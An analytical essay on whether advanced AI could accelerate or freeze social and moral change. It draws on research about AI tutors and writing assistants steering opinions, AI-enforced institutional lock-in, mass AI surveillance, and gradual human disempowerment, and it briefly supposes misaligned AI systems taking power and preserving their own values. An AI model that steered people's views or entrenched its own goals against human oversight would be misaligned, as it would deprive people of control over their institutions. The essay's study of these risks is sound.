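Suppose that 20 percent of people support some reform, and that every child has an AI tutor whose answers lean towards it. Children take nine-tenths of their view from the generation above them and one-tenth from the tutor, and 80 percent would support the reform if they learned only from the tutor. Each generation then closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 80 percent. Support among the young is 26 percent in the first generation, 36 percent in the third and 51 percent in the seventh, about 200 years later. Parents would notice little difference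 between their children's views and their own, even as support grew from a small minority to a majority.

The example assumes that AI tutors steer children toward the same views for two centuries. That is unlikely if companies replace their models every few months and governments disagree about what children should learn, but a government that controlled the tutors for that long could keep those views the same.

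Adults also increasingly learn about their own culture through AI, which summarises books, answers questions about religion and helps them write letters. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes AI as both a mirror and an engine of culture. Language models learn from what people have written, so researchers can use them to measure a culture's associations and ideas. But people also use the same models to write and argue, which changes the culture. Guilbeault and colleagues expect this to make cultural change harder to predict. That is a reason to distrust confident forecasts about the next two centuries, whether they predict fast or slow change.

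There is already some evidence that AI makes writing more uniform. In an experiment Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published in 2024, people who received story ideas from AI wrote stories that readers rated as more creative but that were more alike. Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues found in 2025 that AI writing suggestions made Indian participants write more like Americans. AI writing assistants can also influence opinions. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society, with an AI assistant that favoured one side. The assistant influenced both what people wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards.

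These experiments were short, and people who write similar essays may still hold different values. If the effect is real and lasting, it could speed up reform or slow it down. A new idea could reach a billion people as soon as a popular model began to recommend it, without having to spread from town to town. But fewer people might come up with ideas that seem strange at the time, as abolition did in 1688.

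### Would superintelligent advisers lead people to agree on morals?

If everyone had an adviser that reasoned better than any philosopher, and these advisers led people towards the same moral views, many reforms could happen quickly because hardly anyone would oppose them.

The best reason to expect this is that many moral disputes involve mistakes. People have defended slavery and the subjection of women with false claims about what slaves and women were capable of. Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011) argues that people would largely agree about morals if they knew all the relevant facts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free of distorting influences. No society has come close to those conditions, so past disagreement is weak evidence against his view. The experiments on conspiracy theories give it a little support, because people revised beliefs that mattered to them after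 getting patient answers to their own reasons. The experiment on intellectual humility suggests that AI could also make people more willing to listen. A superintelligent adviser could do both throughout a person's life.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this would be enough. In "Convergence and Compromise", one of the *Better Futures* essays, they ask whether most people would reach the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it. People start from different values, which influence what they ask an adviser to do. A religious believer may want help understanding scripture but not deciding whether to trust it. Others may not want correction, especially if the right answer would require them to give something up.

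Suppose two people's advisers agree that banning cages would spare millions of hens from suffering and raise the price of eggs by a fifth. One still supports the ban and the other opposes it, because they disagree about how much a hen's suffering matters. A superintelligence might find the objective answer, if there is one. Otherwise, each person can only ask what she would think after ideal reflection, and the two might still disagree.

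Readers challenged this view in the newsletter of Forethought, the research group that published the essays. One asked whether greater intelligence would stop people from being too sure of their moral views. The reply was that even if moral truths exist, many people might not act on them. Another reader expected views to diverge as each faction used its own AI to develop its own worldview.

Parfit's conditions are the weak point in the optimistic case. An AI adviser can supply facts and arguments, but it can't free people from distorting influences if they choose the adviser that flatters them. People also seldom start conversations that might change their minds, as the field experiment on basic income showed. Competition among advisers could help a little, since someone misled about medicine or money will suffer for it and may look for a better adviser. Bad moral advice is harder to detect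 because it usually harms someone other than the person who receives it.

Superintelligent advice would therefore probably reduce disagreements about facts much more than disagreements about whose interests count. That could still change a great deal, for example if it established beyond doubt which animals feel pain. But if Brown is right that most people already know eating meat is cruel, proof that fish or hens suffer would only confirm what many of them already believe.

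## Could advanced AI slow or stop social change?

People who gain from a cruel practice have little reason to ask a superintelligent adviser whether the practice is right, but they may well ask how to protect it. If AI is better at defending existing values and institutions than at changing them, the next two centuries could bring less change than the last two.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues in detail that AI will make it possible to build institutions that pursue the same goals for millions of years. The argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, but it doesn't require superintelligence. The paper says little about how likely anyone is to build such institutions.

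### How an institution could last for millions of years

The institution would begin by recording its values exactly. Writing does this poorly, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a technology they had never heard of. With AGI, the founders could store an entire digital mind that understood their aims and could apply them to new cases. Computers can preserve this mind exactly by storing extra information that lets them find and correct errors.

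Copies in different parts of the world would protect the file from fires and earthquakes. Suppose the institution keeps five copies, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on any given day, and replaces any failed copy overnight. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all five on the same day is less than one in two million over a million years. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack would be likely to destroy them all.

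Even if the file storing the original mind stays intact, the AI systems that do the institution's daily work have to learn about the world, and what they learn may change their aims. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting up the original mind to check its successors' proposals whenever there is a difficult decision. It would first have to catch up on events, and a slanted briefing could bias its verdict, so the institution would start many copies, give them the facts in different orders and compare their answers. If the copies disagreed, the institution could choose a safe option and avoid the subject in future. An extremely cautious institution could forbid philosophy and halt technological progress so that few new questions came up.

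Finally, the institution would need enough power to stop anyone from overthrowing it. If AI systems did all its essential work, including policing and fighting, it would not depend on people who might strike or mutiny. It could even assign an AI system to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022, computing power roughly equal to a human brain's could be rented for about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or seven times the world's output. But if the price fell tenfold every decade, which is near the slow end of the historical range they cite, the cost would be under 1 percent of that output after thirty years.

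Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and enforcement solid but are less sure that AI systems would stay loyal. They also point out that an institution could use these methods to protect a process for making changes, such as democratic voting. Abolishing elections would then be almost impossible, but voters could still change everything else.

### Long lives, designed minds and distant stars

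In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill (2025) describes several other ways today's values could last. For example, rulers might stop dying. He imagines Stalin copying his own mind in the 1950s and filling the army, the police and the Politburo with the copies.

Longer lives without copying might matter less. According to Finnveden and colleagues, Anders Sandberg has calculated that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most lose power for other reasons. But the economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Among ordinary citizens, longer lives would delay the replacement of older generations by younger ones, but this would slow social change much less if adults sometimes changed their minds.

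Rulers might also be able to choose their successors' values. MacAskill expects most new minds to be AI systems, whose values their designers can choose, and parents may eventually be able to do the same for their children. Differences in values fade within a century when each generation inherits only half of them, but they would never fade if each generation could choose the next one's values. A dictator who designed his subjects to sincerely approve of him wouldn't need to monitor them.

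People could also make their values permanent. A believer might alter his brain so that he could never doubt his religion, and MacAskill thinks social pressure could push many others to make their moral views unshakeable. If they did so before anyone had made the case for some reform, no argument could persuade them later.

Settling space might preserve the distribution of power. An army attacking another star system would have to cross light-years, and the defenders could see it coming. MacAskill therefore thinks that whoever first settles a star system could probably keep it indefinitely. He acknowledges that ideas could still spread between settlements, so secure borders alone would not stop moral change.

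A government doesn't need all of these technologies at the start. MacAskill describes one that secures itself for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, then another forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If every period carried a 10 percent risk of failure, the government would have a 59 percent chance of surviving the first five, which together last 310 years, but it would fail eventually. If the risk instead started at 10 percent and halved each period, it would have about an 81 percent chance of never failing. For a government to have any chance of lasting forever, its yearly risk of failure has to fall faster than 1/t, where t is its age.

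Finnveden and colleagues think fast technological change would itself push leaders to take the first step. If wars and shifts of power that normally take decades happened within a year or two, leaders would want more stability to survive.

### What does "about a third" mean?

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, or how widely its possible values are spread, will fall by about a third this century. He therefore expects events before 2100 to rule out a good part of the range that now seems possible. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

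The estimate is a judgement for which he gives no calculation. In support, he cites the forecasting site Metaculus, which put the chance of AGI at 77 percent by 2045 and 90 percent by 2100. He thinks AGI would more likely than not lead to explosive growth in technology and industry, and that this growth would probably make one country or alliance far stronger than the rest. Since rulers have so often tried to entrench themselves, he expects some would use the new technology to stay in power.

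Very different forecasts are consistent with MacAskill's figure of a one-third fall in expected variance. The expected variance would fall by a third if this century had a one-in-three chance of settling the future's value completely and otherwise settled nothing. It would also fall by a third if every possible course of events reduced the standard deviation of outcomes by 18 percent. MacAskill also counts events that influence where a society ends up but leave it free to change, such as whether the United States or China becomes dominant. His estimate therefore doesn't mean that social change has a one-in-three chance of stopping.

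### Would values settle down once technology does?

A separate argument for a slowdown doesn't require anyone to want one.

1. Changes in technology, the economy and population cause much of the change in values and institutions.
2. After a period of very fast progress, those changes will slow greatly, because society will run short of new things to invent and of room to grow.
3. Values and institutions will then change much more slowly too.

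The histories of the pill and Taiwanese sugarcane support the first premise, but conflicts of interest also cause change. An heir who loses out under an inheritance rule has a reason to challenge it, for example. Such conflicts may partly explain why Currie and Mace found that social rules changed so often. Some social change would therefore continue even if technology stopped advancing.

The second premise depends on how fast growth becomes. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much energy as people now use. If energy use grew by 30 percent a year, it would match the Sun's entire output in about 117 years, and growth would then have to slow until people could draw on other stars. At 2.5 percent a year, this would take more than 1,200 years. Energy might therefore limit growth within two centuries, but only if growth is explosive. It is harder to say when society would reach what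 MacAskill calls "technological maturity", the point at which it has discovered essentially everything it could, because nobody knows how many inventions remain.

Values would probably keep changing after technology slowed, because they would still have to catch up. If the gap between people's values and present conditions shrank by 5 percent each year, about 5 percent of the original gap would remain after sixty years. If catching up requires new generations, it could take a century or more. An explosion of technology would also leave an unusually large gap to close. On this argument, there might be more social change rather than less for much of the next two centuries.

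Finnveden and colleagues mention another way values might stop changing. In Morris's theory, societies with unsuitable values lose out to their neighbours. But if AI systems worked equally well whatever their owners' values, a democracy and a slaveholding empire could be equally rich and strong, and neither would have to change to compete.

### When models learn from people who learn from models

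Values might also become fixed by accident. Companies train language models on what people write and prefer, and people form opinions partly by talking to the models. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could leave a whole population certain of something false.

In their mathematical model, one AI system and N − 1 people try to estimate the same unknown number. Each person keeps making imperfect measurements and tells the AI what she thinks. The AI combines everyone's estimates and reports the result, which she treats as independent evidence. But the result already includes her estimate, so she counts her evidence twice and then reports her inflated confidence to the AI.

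Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. One unit of confidence that a person passes to the AI comes back to the population as (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. The group becomes permanently certain of a wrong answer if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

because confidence in its early errors then grows faster than new measurements can correct them. At or below 1, everyone eventually finds the truth. With a hundred people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause the problem.

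The condition is harder to meet if the AI averages everyone's confidence instead of adding it up. λ₁ is then 1/(N − 1), and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, which means that people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. Some people may trust a superintelligent adviser that much. But such an adviser could also make its own measurements, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge from sources other than users could prevent lock-in.

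Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model. The copies held opinions on contested questions, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, and consulted an "authority" that was really summarising their own views. On all four questions tested, the group ended up close to one extreme. This is weak evidence about people, because the copies were told to consult the authority and update their views.

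To look for the effect in real life, they analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. The range of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages narrowed among people using GPT-4 but widened among those using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the most active 1 percent of users, diversity fell on all six measures after such switches, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

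Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain what caused the drops. The topics people raise with a chatbot are also an imperfect guide to their values, because someone may stop asking about abortion without changing their mind about it.

Giving everyone a personal assistant wouldn't necessarily help, since each assistant could become an echo chamber for its user. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, such assistants double the lag between users' values and present conditions. But by the model's formula, an assistant that updated its picture of the user five times as fast would lengthen the lag by only a fifth, so designers can reduce the problem considerably if they want to.

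### Fast change that people no longer control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises nearly the opposite worry, that institutions could change quickly while people gradually lose influence over them, even without a sudden AI takeover.

People influence institutions by voting and by choosing what to buy, but also because institutions need them. A government that depends on taxpayers and soldiers can't ignore them for long, but it could if AI did most of the work and fighting. People might also lose influence over culture, which they now shape by deciding what to make and pass on. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could speed up cultural evolution, but the ideas that spread fastest might not be the ones that serve people best. These losses of influence could also reinforce one another. For example, a company could grow rich by replacing its workers, then use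 the money to lobby against rules that would protect them.

If they are right, reformers would lose the kind of help they got from sugarcane in Taiwan and from industry in Britain. In a society that didn't need people's labour, public opinion could move 40 points towards a reform without giving anyone in power a reason to adopt it.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that the process could begin before AI systems work alone. It argues that workers will probably first compete with teams of people and AI. The teams' output could displace work that people do by themselves if it costs less, even if it reflects human values less well.

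Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out resistance. The loops that Kulveit and colleagues describe all make the problem worse, but people have historically noticed what a technology was doing to them and fought back. He expects some of the greatest upheavals to come from people anticipating advanced AI, much as customers who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. The AI company employees who asked for a slower pace in July 2026 were reacting in advance in this way.

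This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power without resisting. But resistance works best while institutions still need the people who resist. Workers can win a strike if their employer can't replace them, but once AI can replace nearly everyone, it may be too late to strike. Whether Jedlička or Kulveit is right therefore depends partly on how early people act.

### Why past regimes did not last

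Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove all the dangers that brought down past regimes: foreign armies, the deaths of leaders, new technologies and rebellion. For example, a world government would have no foreign enemies, and loyal AI soldiers would not join coups.

Their reply is strongest if one institution already dominates the world, and much weaker if several powers have advanced AI. Rivals can undermine a regime without invading it. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. Japan had almost given up guns when an American fleet arrived in 1853 and gave it a reason to rearm. A country that banned new ideas while its rivals pursued them would risk falling behind in the same way.

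Rivals could still agree to stop competing. MacAskill thinks two countries might sign a treaty and build their military AI systems to obey it, if each could inspect the other's systems well enough to trust them. A country that lags far behind may also survive if it is dangerous to attack. North Korea has nuclear weapons, and one family has ruled it since 1948, although South Korea is many times richer.

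Founders can also get their own values wrong. If Americans had locked in their constitution in 1925, alcohol would still be illegal, and most of the people who voted to repeal Prohibition eight years later would have regretted that. Knowing this, founders might prefer to leave room for amendment. A dictator who is certain of his views, or who cares mainly about staying in power, has less reason to do so.

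Checking successor AIs against the original also has a weakness, because the original may be unable to tell whether a successor has changed its aims or noticed a real mistake. The AI that has learned most about a new situation is the most likely to have done either. If the original always overrules its successor, the institution keeps its mistakes and may handle new dangers badly. But a clever, faulty argument could mislead an original that sometimes gives way.

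The institution's founders would also have to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think this is feasible with enough time, partly because a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods without fear of competitors. They think failure would more likely leave misaligned AI systems in power than bring back ordinary politics, and those systems might keep their own values in place.

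### Could humanity postpone the irreversible choices?

Some philosophers who worry about permanent mistakes have proposed a "long reflection". Humanity would first reduce its risk of destruction to a low level. It would then put off irreversible projects, such as settling other star systems, until people had worked out what is really valuable. This would deliberately slow some kinds of institutional change, but moral debate could continue and might speed up.

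In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) quotes proposed lengths for the long reflection of centuries or more from Toby Ord, perhaps tens of thousands of years from Hilary Greaves and colleagues, and perhaps a million years from MacAskill. He objects that many small choices in ordinary life add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. Preventing such changes for centuries would take a much stronger and more intrusive authority than preventing nuclear war would.

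Even the first step may involve an irreversible choice. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* points out that ending the risk of nuclear war might require a world government or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Whether to create either is the sort of decision people were supposed to reflect on first. The authority that protected the reflection would also have much of the power needed to end the debate and impose its own values.

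Postponing particular decisions is more realistic. MacAskill suggests, for example, making new global arrangements explicitly temporary and limiting claims to resources in space. Countries could make these limits easier to accept now by agreeing that they would apply only once an intelligence explosion had begun or the space economy had reached 1 percent of the size of the Earth's. Such an agreement might keep some choices open for a few decades, though a country about to win the race for those resources would be tempted to break it.

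### Which of these could happen within two hundred years?

An institution needs to last only a century or two to matter on this timescale, far less than a million years. National constitutions have a life expectancy of nineteen years. If their risk of ending were constant from year to year, only about one in 37,000 would last two centuries. For half to last that long, the yearly risk would have to fall to about 0.35 percent, a fifteenth of its present level. AI police and soldiers that reliably obeyed a government might lower the risk that far, even without perfect copies or designed citizens.

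Lock-in within one country therefore seems much more likely than global lock-in, which would also require one power to dominate or all the major powers to agree. If technology advances as fast as MacAskill expects, a government could have the necessary systems within decades. Gradual disempowerment could happen just as soon, since it requires only that AI become cheaper than people for most of the important work.

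Some of the other routes are slower or easier to reverse. Even near the speed of light, settlers could travel at most 200 light-years in two centuries, so who owns distant stars would matter mostly to later generations. A feedback loop between people and language models could narrow the range of opinions people hold within years, but companies could weaken it by changing how they train the next model.

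A society might also change very quickly and then stop. Suppose superintelligence triples the pace of moral and institutional change for 40 years, and then a government locks everything in place. By year 40, the society has gone through 120 years' worth of ordinary change. Compared with the same society without superintelligence, it is 20 years ahead at year 100 and 80 years behind at year 200. Neither gap reaches the 100 years' worth of change that counts as a large difference, even though nobody in the society has been able to reform anything since year 40.
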